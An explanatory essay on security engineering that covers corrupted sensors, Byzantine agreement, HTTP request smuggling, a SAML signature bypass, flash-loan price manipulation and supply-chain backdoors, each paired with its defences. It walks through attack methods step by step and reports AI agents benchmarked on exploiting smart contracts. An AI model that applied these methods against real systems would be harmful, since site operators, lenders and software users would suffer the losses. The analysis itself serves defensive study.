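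Here $z$ is the difference between two possible states, and the left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ between those states at least once in $T$ measurements. For five sensors that all measure the same level, the count is always five. The condition is then $5 > 2q$, so the system tolerates two corrupted sensors but not three. In general, recovery is impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors or more.

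Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems reach this maximum. But "almost all" refers to matrices chosen without special structure, and engineered systems have plenty of it. Suppose the town buys three level gauges and two flow meters, and the net flow into the tank is constant. A single level gauge is enough, because two successive readings give the flow. A flow meter shows how fast the level is changing but not the level itself. Removing four sensors could leave only a flow meter, so this five-sensor system tolerates just one corrupted sensor. An attacker who controls two of the level gauges can shift both by the same amount, and their readings will still be consistent with the flow meters.

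Checking readings against the laws of physics catches careless attackers, such as one whose false readings show the level dropping by half in a second, but it doesn't allow the defender to beat this bound. The bound holds even for a defender with a perfect model of how the system behaves. The false readings in the proof follow exactly the path that the system would have taken from a different starting state, so they pass every check based on that model.

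The theorem also leaves out other difficulties the defender faces. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the condition guarantees exact recovery when there is no noise. Real sensors are noisy, which lets an attacker hide small changes. Even when the readings determine the state, computing it is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. The theorem is still the standard result, and *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives the same condition.

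### Agreement between several computers

The town might also worry about the controller itself and install several that vote on what the valve should do. But a corrupted sensor can send 40 to one controller and 80 to another, and they will then disagree even though both are working.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem in terms of generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. All the loyal generals must use the same value, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the value he sent. With ordinary messages, tolerating $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ generals.

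Three participants can't tolerate one traitor. Suppose a sensor sends readings to two controllers, B and C. B receives 80 from the sensor, but C tells B that the sensor sent 40. Either C or the sensor is corrupted, and B cannot tell which. If C is corrupted, the rules require B to use 80, so B has to use the sensor's value whatever C claims. By the same reasoning, C has to use 40 if it received 40. A corrupted sensor can therefore make B and C disagree by sending them different values.

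A fourth participant solves this. Each of the three controllers passes the value it received to the other two and takes the majority, so the others outvote a single corrupted controller.

If the sensor signs its values and nobody can forge the signature, C can't invent a reading of 40. If B and C hold two different signed values, they know that the sensor sent both, and they can fall back on the same default. This works for any number of traitors, provided that messages arrive within a known time, though agreement is only meaningful with at least two loyal participants. The valve still needs a majority of working controllers if it obeys their vote.

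But computers can agree on a reading that is false. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method only ensures that every working computer uses the same input, so a missile defence system needs several radars as well as several computers. Signatures reduce the number of participants needed for agreement, but five water-level sensors that sign every reading still tolerate only two corrupted ones.

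### What counts as a separate source

With these bounds, a designer can ask how many independent sources an attacker must corrupt, instead of whether the system can be fooled. This question is more useful because the designer can change the answer. But separate sensors are not necessarily independent. If all five level sensors are the same ultrasonic model, hanging side by side above the water, one loudspeaker might corrupt all of them. If they share an unprotected cable, one device clipped to it can replace all five readings.

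Signatures help with the second of these problems. In the theorem, tampering with a sensor's link counts the same as tampering with the sensor. If each sensor signs with its own key, someone with access to the cable cannot impersonate all five, and has to attack each sensor or its key. A valid signature then shows which sensor sent the reading, but not whether the reading is true. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* makes a similar point about AI systems, comparing them to scientific instruments that somebody has to calibrate against reality.

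The loudspeaker problem calls for sensors that work on different physical principles. The town could combine an ultrasonic sensor with a float and a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank. An attacker might still corrupt all three, but would probably need different equipment for each. Aircraft get similar protection from combining GPS with inertial systems and ground beacons. A receiver that uses several satellite systems offers less protection, since a broadband jammer can cover all their frequencies. Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining sensors does not completely defend against attacks on the sensors' hardware. The bounds suggest the same, since adding sensors raises the number an attacker must corrupt, but that number remains finite.

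### Acting safely without knowing the level

A controller can sometimes avoid an accident without knowing the true state. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can control up to $s$ sensors, enough to make the state unrecoverable. If the system stays observable after any $s$ sensors are removed, only finitely many states fit the data, and the controller can then choose an action that is safe for all of them.

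In the tank example with up to three corrupted sensors, the readings 40, 40, 40, 80, 80 leave two possible levels, 40 and 80. Suppose that the level must stay below 90 and that the controller may use at most half of the remaining margin in each step, which is a simple case of the safety condition that Tan and colleagues use. Ignoring the water that the town draws, the controller could add 25 points if the level were 40, but only 5 if it were 80, so it adds 5 to be safe in both cases. A controller that used the majority reading could add 25 and flood the street if the level were really 80.

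Checking every possible state takes a lot of computation when there are many sensors, because the controller may have to consider every combination of sensors that the attacker could have corrupted. Tan and colleagues offer a faster method that uses looser bounds, so it is sometimes more cautious than necessary. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) applies a similar approach to nonlinear systems and also depends on redundant sensors.

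However, an attacker can also exploit the controller's caution. If the tank is nearly empty and two corrupted sensors read 89, a controller that allows for three corrupted sensors has to treat 89 as a possible true level, so it barely opens the valve. This prevents a flood but leaves the town without water. If running out of water is as dangerous as a flood, perhaps because the fire brigade relies on the tank, there may be no valve setting that is safe at both levels, and somebody will have to check the tank in person.

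## Working and trading with other parties

The town could put a gateway between the internet and the tank controller to block any command that sets a target above 90. Suppose somebody sends `SET 0100`. The gateway follows a programming convention in which a leading zero marks a number in base eight, so it reads the number as 64 and passes the command on. The controller ignores the leading zero, reads the number as 100 and floods the street.

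Each program reads the message correctly by its own convention, so a proof about either one alone would not reveal the problem. The pattern given earlier for tank commands would prevent it by rejecting `0100`, but only if at least one of the programs enforces the pattern.

### How two web servers lose count

On most large websites, a front-end server, or proxy, receives everyone's requests, blocks forbidden ones and forwards the rest to a back-end server over shared connections. In version 1.1 of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, requests follow one another with nothing in between, so the back end has to use each request's stated length to work out where the next one starts.

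HTTP/1.1 has two main ways to state the length of a request's body. One header gives the total number of bytes. Another announces that the body will arrive in chunks, each preceded by its own length, with a chunk of length zero at the end. An attack called request smuggling exploits this choice. Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2025), in *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks*, give an example that works like this:

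1. The attacker sends a request that states its length both ways, with a stray semicolon in the header that announces chunks.
2. The proxy ignores the malformed header, counts 51 bytes of body and forwards everything as one harmless request.
3. The back end is more lenient. It overlooks the semicolon and reads the body as chunks. The first chunk has length zero, so it considers the request finished.
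4. It treats the remaining bytes as a new request, which the proxy never checked. This one asks for an administrator's page that the proxy would have blocked.

If the leftover bytes are only the start of a request, the back end joins them to the next data that arrives, which may come from another user. James Kettle, who directs research at the web security company PortSwigger, says in *HTTP/1.1 must die* that this usually lets the attacker take over the whole site. He describes a flaw of this kind inside Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web. The flaw exposed more than 24 million websites. A colleague of his stumbled on it while testing something else, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours.

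Smuggling could be possible even between servers that follow the HTTP standard closely, according to a report that Nottingham (2021) passed on to the HTTP working group in *Should servers interpret Transfer-Encoding in 1.0 requests?* The draft standard said that when a message has both a Transfer-Encoding and a Content-Length header, Transfer-Encoding overrides Content-Length, but also that the message "ought to be handled as an error". The proxy Squid accepted these messages by default, while the web server nginx began rejecting them in June 2021. Dounin (2021), in *Disabled requests with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding*, explained that although the standard defined how to handle them, hardly anyone except attackers would send one.

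AI systems can now find new disagreements by reading the standards. For *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) split 138 internet standards into 15,000 fragments and had a language model invent unusual requests from each. The system tried the resulting 30,000 ideas on 30,000 websites whose owners allow such testing, and found roughly 700 vulnerable targets. One idea, based on a sentence in a standard, was to send a request with a content type that belongs only in servers' responses. This worked on more than 200 sites, including an American bank's. The model suggested, and Kettle confirmed, that servers often use the same code to parse requests and responses, so they apply response-only rules to requests.

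### A signed login that two parsers read differently

The two parsers can also be in the same program. Many companies have their staff log in through an identity provider, which sends each website a signed statement naming the user. The statement passes through the user's own browser, so the website has to check that the user hasn't altered it.

In SAML, a common format for these statements, the provider computes a hash of the statement, a short fingerprint that changes if the statement does. It puts the hash in a small block and signs the block. The website recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the block, then separately checks the signature on the block.

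GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (March 2025) explains how the signature check failed in ruby-saml, an open-source library that used two different parsers during the check. NVD's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025) notes that the two parsers could build entirely different structures from the same input. An attacker needed one valid signature made with the right key, for example from logging in to his own ordinary account. He could then send a message with two signature blocks, arranged so that each parser found a different one.

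The library used one parser to get the genuine signed block and the other to get the genuine signature, and these matched. It then hashed a forged statement, which might name an administrator, and compared the result with a hash in the other block. These also matched, because the attacker had computed that hash. Nobody had signed it, but both checks passed, so the attacker could log in as anyone without breaking any cryptography.

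GitHub points out that the library would have been secure in this case, even with two parsers, if it had taken the hash from the block whose signature it had just checked. The first repair kept both parsers because removing one would have broken compatibility with other software. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* later showed how to bypass the login check in one of the patched versions, partly by using a declaration that caused an error when the library converted the statement to a standard form. The conversion returned an empty string instead of stopping, so the library checked the hash of an empty string, which anyone can compute in advance.

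### Getting both sides to agree

The cleanest remedy is a format with only one way to express each thing. HTTP/2 gives every message a single unambiguous length, and Kettle expects it to remove nearly all request smuggling if every server behind the proxy uses it. But many proxies accept HTTP/2 from browsers and translate it into HTTP/1.1 for the back end, which adds another length value that servers can disagree about. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a 2026 flaw in the translation code of Vinyl Cache, a widely used program formerly called Varnish, that let a two-byte header name smuggle requests through.

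Strict rejection also works, but the obstacle is mainly commercial. Kettle reported one mismatch to Amazon's cloud division, which already knew about it. Amazon had chosen not to change the default because doing so would break some very old programs that send malformed requests.

The designers of the early internet encouraged this sort of tolerance, advising people to be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they receive. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that tolerance makes programs drift apart over time. If existing servers accept a faulty message, programs that send it survive, and every new server then has to accept it too. If they reject it, the author of the faulty program has to fix it. Either situation sustains itself, so a company that becomes strict while others stay tolerant mostly loses customers.

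Topcuoglu and colleagues offer a way to keep the old protocol. Each server attaches a record of how it read the request, including the address, the host name and the length. The next server compares this record with its own reading and closes the connection if they differ. In the smuggling example, the back end would compare 51 with 0 and close the connection. In tests of four common proxies, the modified versions took 0.2 to 14.4 percent longer to respond. The servers need a shared secret key so that an attacker can't forge the record, which makes the method better suited to one company's own servers than to servers run by strangers. The method also can't detect a mistake that every server makes in the same way.

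### Secure alone, broken together

Parties that agree on what every message says can still run protocols that interfere with each other. For example, the tank controller might recognise its operator by sending a fresh random number for the operator's device to sign. An attacker can't produce the signature, and old signatures are useless because the number changes each time. Then the operator's employer introduces a second protocol, also secure by itself, in which a time clock displays a random number and staff sign it with the same device and key to prove they came to work.

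An attacker who controls the time clock can now open a session with the tank controller, show the controller's number on the clock for the operator to sign, and forward the signature to the controller. Because the signature is correct and the number is fresh, the controller accepts the attacker's commands.

Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, showed that an attacker could design the second protocol for this purpose, and that it could be very strong on its own. The usual defence is to give each protocol its own key or to identify the protocol in every signed message. Either defence would stop the time clock attack, but no proof about the controller's protocol alone would have shown that it was needed.

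A stronger kind of proof takes the surroundings into account. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, starts from an imaginary trusted service that performs the task perfectly. The proof has to show that, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is a *simulator* that can produce the same effects while dealing only with the ideal service. An observer chooses everyone's inputs, sees all the outputs and talks to the attacker throughout, and still can't tell the two situations apart. The observer can stand in for any other protocols that are running at the same time. So if a larger system is secure with the ideal service, it stays secure when the real protocol takes the service's place. (The basic theorem assumes that the protocol doesn't share its secret keys with others, which the time clock violates.)

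Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties who initially share only a communication channel cannot have this guarantee even for a commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value now and reveals it later, and the receiver learns nothing about it in between.

If the sender is dishonest, the simulator must tell the ideal service the sealed value. It can't rewind the sender and try again, because the observer would notice, so it has to work out the value from the messages alone. But a dishonest receiver could then run the same procedure on the same messages and learn the value early, so the commitment would not hide it.

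The standard solution is to give both parties a random string that neither of them chose. In the proof, the simulator generates the string along with a secret that lets it open envelopes. In practice nobody should know such a secret, so both parties have to trust whoever generated the string. The proof covers more of the protocol's surroundings, but the string's generator becomes part of the trusted computing base.

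Composability also preserves only the properties specified for the ideal service. If that service is a market that will lend against any price, a perfectly composable implementation will too.

### A lender that believes a market price

A smart contract is a program that can hold and pay out money by itself. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Usually the code is public and anyone can call it. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain, then carry out the whole attack in one transaction that takes effect completely or not at all.

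Many of these contracts trade with each other. A simple exchange is a pool of $x$ tokens and $y$ dollars that accepts any trade which keeps $x \cdot y$ constant. The price of a token is $y/x$. Suppose a separate lending contract reads this price and lends up to 75 percent of the value of any tokens that a borrower deposits as collateral. Ignoring fees, a trader with a million dollars can do the following:

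| Stage | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Price in dollars | Trader holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 dollars |
| After buying | 500 | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 500 tokens |
| After borrowing | 500 | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 1,500,000 dollars |

The product stays at a billion throughout, as the pool's rule requires. The lender values 500 tokens at 4,000 dollars each, or 2,000,000 dollars in total, and lends 75 percent of that, which is 1,500,000 dollars. The trader never repays the loan and makes a profit of 500,000 dollars.

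The lender is left with 500 tokens that were worth 500,000 dollars before the attack, so it has lost a million dollars. Half of that million goes to whoever first sells tokens into the overpriced pool.

The trader doesn't need to be rich, because some contracts offer "flash loans", which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. He can borrow the first million, run the attack, repay the loan and keep the profit.

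The attack doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the trader adds a fraction $a$ of the pool's dollars $Y$, he pays on average $(1+a)$ times the old price for each token, while the final price is $(1+a)^2$ times the old one. The tokens therefore appear to be worth $(1+a)$ times what they cost him. If the lender pays out a fraction $L$ of the apparent value, his profit is

$$aY\,[L(1+a)-1]$$

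which is positive when $a$ is greater than $1/L - 1$. With $L$ at 75 percent, he has to add more than a third of the dollars already in the pool. A large pool makes this expensive, but a flash loan can cover the expense.

Every step follows the code of both contracts. The price the lender reads is real, in that the pool would trade at it, but the trader has artificially moved it.

### What failed in the large losses

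In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about 110 million dollars from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, by a similar method. He used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of Mango's token. Then he bought the token on the exchanges Mango used to price it. The price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour, and he borrowed against the winning account's paper profit.

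Mango's code worked as its designers intended, and the price feed reported prices from actual trades. The specification was flawed because it treated a brief price in a thin market as money the platform could recover. An audit could have confirmed that the code matched the specification without preventing the loss.

Eisenberg called the trades a legal and profitable strategy. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he told Mango anything false.

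Balancer, an exchange made of pools, lost roughly 128 million dollars in November 2025 because of a rounding flaw. Its contracts are supposed to round every calculation in the pool's favour, but one step in some of its pools rounded in the trader's favour. This hardly matters for ordinary amounts, but rounding 8.9 down to 8 is an error of about 10 percent. The attacker reduced the pools' balances to a few of the smallest possible units, where rounding errors are that large, and repeated tiny trades until the errors added up.

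Balancer's code did not do what its designers intended. Several firms had audited this generation of its contracts, including Certora, which specialises in formal verification, but auditors examine only particular contracts and prove only particular properties. These pools did round in a trader's favour, so nobody can have soundly proved that they never would. A proof of the right property would have prevented this kind of loss.

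In the largest thefts of 2026, KelpDAO lost 290 million dollars and Drift Protocol lost 285 million, according to Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026), from September, which links both to a North Korean hacking group. KelpDAO's tokens were stolen through a bridge, a system that passes messages between blockchains, after the bridge accepted a forged message. Drift's attackers deceived people who held its administrative keys. Whale Alert sees the same shift across the year, from contract bugs towards stolen keys, deceived staff and bridges that verify messages badly. An audit of the lending or trading code alone would not cover any of these weaknesses.

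A forged message can also contain a false price. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that an attacker sent the lending platform Hydration a fake price update that valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. Nobody had traded at that price, so better authentication of the price source would have stopped this attack, though it would not have stopped the one on Mango.

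Ordinary coding errors still cause losses. The security company SlowMist lists a lending pool that lost about a million dollars in October 2026. When the date changed at midnight, the contract counted a scheduled repayment as received although no money had arrived, which let the attacker borrow the same amount again.

### AI agents that look for contract flaws

Contracts are convenient for testing AI attackers because a researcher can run a private copy of the blockchain and count the simulated money an agent steals. In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of ten models on 405 contracts that people had exploited since 2020. Between them, the models produced working attacks on 207. Some of those attacks were probably in the models' training data, but the models also succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts exploited after March 2025, when the training data for the newest models ended.

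Two agents also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth about 3,700 dollars in total. Running one of the agents over all the contracts cost about 3,500 dollars, so it barely paid for itself. Models have improved and become much cheaper since then. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm reported that a new model could exploit about 72 percent of the flaws in their own test set, up from about 32 percent for a model released six months earlier.

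A developer can run the same agents before putting any money into a contract, which gives the defence an advantage. But an agent that looks only for departures from the intended behaviour would find Balancer's flaw and miss Mango's. To find both, the developer has to ask the agent to make money by any means.

### Better prices and better specifications

A lender can defend itself against the trader in the example by using an average price. Suppose it averages over 30 minutes, and the blockchain processes a batch of transactions every 12 seconds. The price is 4,000 for one batch and 1,000 for the other 149, so the average is 1,020. The trader could then borrow only 382,500 dollars against tokens that cost him a million. To do better he would have to keep the price high for many minutes, while other people sell him overpriced tokens. (This assumes that other people have tokens to sell. If the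 attacker owns most of them, holding the price up is cheaper.)

However, an average lags behind real falls in price. If the token drops from 1,000 dollars to 500, the average five minutes later is still about 917. The lender would then pay out 688 dollars against a token that sells for 500. It could instead use the lower of the average and the current price, which protects it against both a brief artificial spike and a real fall. But then an attacker can push the current price down for a moment to make honest borrowers' loans look unsafe, and buy their collateral cheaply when the lender sells it.

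Using several price sources helps to the extent that they are independent. The median of five tolerates two corrupted ones, as with the water-level sensors. But Mango's price came from more than one exchange, and Eisenberg raised it by buying on them. Exchanges that trade the same token are never fully independent, because traders who profit from price differences soon spread a price change from one to the others.

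Another defence is to limit how much the lender will lend against any one token. With a limit of 200,000 dollars, the attack is still profitable. The trader spends a million dollars, but he can borrow 200,000 by depositing only 67 of his 500 tokens, then sell the rest back to the pool for about 929,000, for a profit of about 129,000. The limit does ensure that the lender can't lose more than 200,000 dollars on this token. For a lender with many kinds of collateral, that may be the most dependable protection available.

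The last reply is to write the economic goal into the specification and prove it. "Loans never exceed 75 percent of the collateral's value at the current price" is easy to prove but useless, because the example satisfies it. A better attempt would value the collateral at what the pool would pay for all of it. Selling the 500 tokens back would return exactly the million the trader paid, so the lender would offer 750,000 and the trader would lose money.

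The trader can get around this too. He deposits 250 tokens, which the pool would buy for 666,667 dollars, and borrows 500,000 dollars. Then he sells his other 250 tokens to the pool for 666,667 dollars, which leaves him with 1,166,667. The property was true when the lender made the loan, but this sale made it false, because the lender's tokens would now fetch only 333,333 dollars.

A useful property has to hold whatever trades come afterwards, so the lender needs a price that traders can't move. If it never lends more than 750 dollars per token, whatever the market price, it can prove that it will get its money back as long as it can sell each token for at least 750 dollars. The lender has to judge for itself how likely that is, because it depends on what other people will pay.

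## Accepting updates: replacing code without letting an attacker replace it

If someone discovers a flaw in the tank controller's network code, the manufacturer can repair it only if the controller accepts updates. But an update channel exists to change what the controller does. An attacker who gets a file through it doesn't need a weird machine or a false reading, because the controller will run the attacker's program.

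A strict format like the one for commands doesn't solve this, because nobody can list in advance all the programs a future repair might require. The controller has to accept programs its designers never saw, so its security against malicious updates depends on how it decides which ones to endorse.

### From the source code to the valve

Programmers write the source code for an update and combine it with components from other people, called dependencies. A build server compiles all this into a file the controller can run. The manufacturer signs the file, a server distributes it, and the controller checks the signature and installs it.

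| Stage | What an attacker gains there | What still looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A change that every later stage treats as genuine | The build and the signature |
| Dependency | Access to every program that uses the component | The manufacturer's own code |
| Build | A program that doesn't match its source | The source and the signature |
| Signature | The power to make any file look official | The source and the build server |
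| Distribution | The power to withhold updates or offer old ones | The signature on the old version |
| Installation | Whatever privileges the installer has | Everything before it |

In March 2024 a programmer, Andres Freund, noticed that logging in to a Linux test system over SSH, the standard tool for remote administration, took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a data compression library (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). SSH doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified SSH to work with the program that starts system services, and that modification loaded xz as a side effect.

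Most of the backdoor was in the project's public source repository, disguised as test files. The script that activated it was only in the project's release archives, so, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out, reading the repository revealed nothing wrong. Freund thought that the person who had added the files was probably involved, because they had discussed "fixes" for the backdoor's side effects on several mailing lists. If so, a signature from that person would have been genuine.

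### Programs that don't match their source

The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, planted a tool on its build server instead of changing its source repository. When the company's Orion product started compiling, the tool replaced one source file with a version that had a backdoor. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it restored the original file afterwards. *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an analysis which found that the tool also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, since a failure might have alerted the developers.

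SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 of them received it, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* by GAO, the US government's audit office. The attackers later exploited a much smaller group, which included federal agencies.

Someone who suspects the build server can recompile the source elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the compiler is malicious. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler that is written in its own language:

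1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Compile this source once, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source. The installed compiler will put them back every time somebody recompiles it.

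*Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson later confirmed he had done this. A colleague found out because a bug in the backdoor made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Freund's discovery also depended on a defect in the attacker's work. Routine security checks found neither backdoor, so some well-made ones may well remain undiscovered.

### Worms in a package registry

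Most programs today have far more dependencies than anyone reads. JavaScript programmers get theirs from npm, a public registry, and their tools often download new versions automatically.

On March 31, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular npm package, after tricking its lead maintainer with a fake web conference. CPO Magazine reported that the versions were available for three hours. During that time, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them. The process had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway.

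A thief with that certificate could have signed malware as OpenAI. But Macs also check for Apple's separate approval, and OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse new approvals under the old certificate. The signature alone would therefore not have gotten new malware past a Mac's default protections.

In May, attackers compromised TanStack, another family of npm packages, without stealing a password. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that sets standards for secure builds, explains how. The attackers proposed a code change, as any outsider can, and a misconfigured test ran it with the project's own privileges. The code planted malicious files in a cache shared with the release process. When the release process loaded those files, they took its temporary publishing credential from memory. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*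 (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions were published in six minutes.

Each of those versions had a valid signed statement naming the repository and build process it came from. The statements were accurate, because the genuine build process had published the packages while running the attacker's code.

The malware reached two employee devices at OpenAI and stole credentials from source repositories that also held signing certificates. After the Axios incident, the company had begun setting its tools to refuse very new packages, but OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) acknowledges that those two devices didn't have the new settings yet.

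The TanStack malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. This type of worm searches an infected computer for npm credentials, adds itself to every package those credentials can publish, and then infects whoever installs those packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an outbreak in August that began with one maintainer's account and reached more than 430 packages. (Two billion is the number of times people install those packages in a month, not the number of infections.) By October, such worms were common enough to justify the title of Trent (2026), *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

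npm packages used to run scripts automatically during installation, and ChainDrop typically spread this way. Version 12 of npm's installer, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in July, blocks these scripts unless the user allows them. So in August it was dangerous to update packages promptly and also dangerous not to have updated the installer. Blocking the scripts doesn't stop every attack, either. In July, Microsoft (2026) analysed malicious packages that ran their code only when a program loaded them.

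### An update that was only data

A faulty update can do as much damage as a malicious one. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released new rules for recognising attacks that sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The rules referred to 21 input values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. This hadn't mattered before because earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never read it. One of the new rules required that value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed. A checking tool had assumed there would be 21 values when it approved the rules. As with the two web servers that lost count, each component was consistent with its own assumptions about the message, but those assumptions differed.

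CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) correctly states that the rules were configuration data, not code. That is why the company could send them out so quickly, without a new release of the program. But data that can crash the core of an operating system needs the same care as code. CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

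### Separating the keys

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a public specification for update systems that should survive the theft of some of their keys. It divides the work of signing among four roles:

- *Root* lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys stay offline, for example in a safe.
- *Targets* signs the size and hash of each file that clients may install.
- *Snapshot* signs a list of the current versions of these records, so that nobody can combine old records with new ones.
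- *Timestamp* frequently signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. A computer does this automatically, so its key has to be online.

Suppose an attacker controls the tank's network connection and offers last year's update, which has a valid signature and a known flaw. The controller rejects it because it has already recorded a higher version number. If the attacker instead keeps replaying the current records to hide a new update, the timestamp expires and the controller can raise an alarm. The controller still doesn't get the update, and TUF's designers concede that someone who controls the connection can always prevent delivery.

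A thief who steals only the timestamp key can't make the controller install anything new. TUF forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. TanStack's release process broke this principle because an automated job held a credential that was sufficient to publish. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes staged publishing, an option npm now offers that comes closer to this principle. With it, the automated job can only propose a release, and a maintainer has to approve it.

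### Three signatures out of five

Each role in TUF can also require several signatures. Suppose the manufacturer gives keys to five employees, and the controller installs an update only if at least three of them have signed it. A thief who steals two keys can't get an update installed, and if two employees lose their keys, the other three can still send a repair.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of stealing any particular key, independently of the others. (This ignores the possibility of forging signatures, which would require an advance in mathematics.) The chance of getting at least three is

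$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single key.

Now suppose that all five employees look at updates with the same program, which shows them what they are about to sign, and that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of corrupting it. The corrupted program shows everyone the genuine update while their keys sign a malicious one. The attacker's overall chance is then

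$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.058$$

Requiring all five signatures would reduce this only to about 5 percent, and adding a sixth employee who uses the same program wouldn't help. The five keys can all fail together, just as one loudspeaker could fool the five identical water-level sensors.

The manufacturer can do better by having employees use different tools. If no more than two employees share a tool, corrupting one tool yields at most two signatures. Five employees therefore need at least three tools, and these must have as little in common as possible. If all the tools rely on the same build server, an attack like the one on SolarWinds would still get signatures from all five employees, even if they are all honest.

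If an attacker obtains enough root keys, TUF advises assuming that they have already taken over the clients and that "safely recovering from it is nearly impossible". Somebody would have to visit the tank to install new keys.

### Comparing independent builds

The five employees can avoid relying on the build server if each compiles the source separately and signs only when the results match. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible because they record the time or list files in an unpredictable order. Programmers have to remove such differences one by one.

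A reproducible build would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor to anyone who compiled the genuine source on a clean machine. According to SLSA, independent rebuilding also protects against the cache attack on TanStack, because the rebuilder doesn't share the original project's cache. Rebuilding would have worked less well for xz, because anyone who rebuilt the program from the released archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. A build from the repository would have differed, but only someone who already distrusted the archives had a reason to make that comparison.

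If everybody uses the same malicious compiler, all their builds will also match. David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling deals with Thompson's attack by using a second compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its published source and $T$ a different compiler for the same language. The test has two steps:

$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s)$$

Here $T(s)$ means the program that $T$ produces from $s$. The files $A$ and $B$ will usually differ, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But if $A$ has not been tampered with, both behave as $s$ prescribes, so they must give identical output when they compile the same source. If $A$ was also built from $s$ by a copy of itself, it produces $A$ again when it compiles $s$, so $C$ should equal $A$ byte for byte.

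If $A$ contains Thompson's backdoor, it puts the backdoor into its output, while $B$ does not, so the comparison fails. The compiler $T$ can be slow or even contain backdoors, as long as it translates $s$ correctly. To go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. But a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

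### Publishing releases and waiting

A manufacturer can also record every release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each new entry changes a short summary of the whole log, and outside observers keep copies of earlier summaries. The controller refuses any update that isn't in the log. A thief who signs a special version for one town's tank therefore has to publish its hash in the log, where the manufacturer can see it.

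The log doesn't stop the installation, so it helps only if someone is watching. In the TanStack attack, both build runs that published malicious packages failed because a test detected a problem. SLSA says that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

Releasing updates in stages gives people time to notice a faulty or malicious one before it reaches everyone. If CrowdStrike had sent its rules to 1 percent of the affected computers first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. Users can get a similar benefit by waiting to install updates. Robert notes that pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, now refuses any version less than 24 hours old by default. That delay would have kept out the malicious Axios versions, which were available for three hours.

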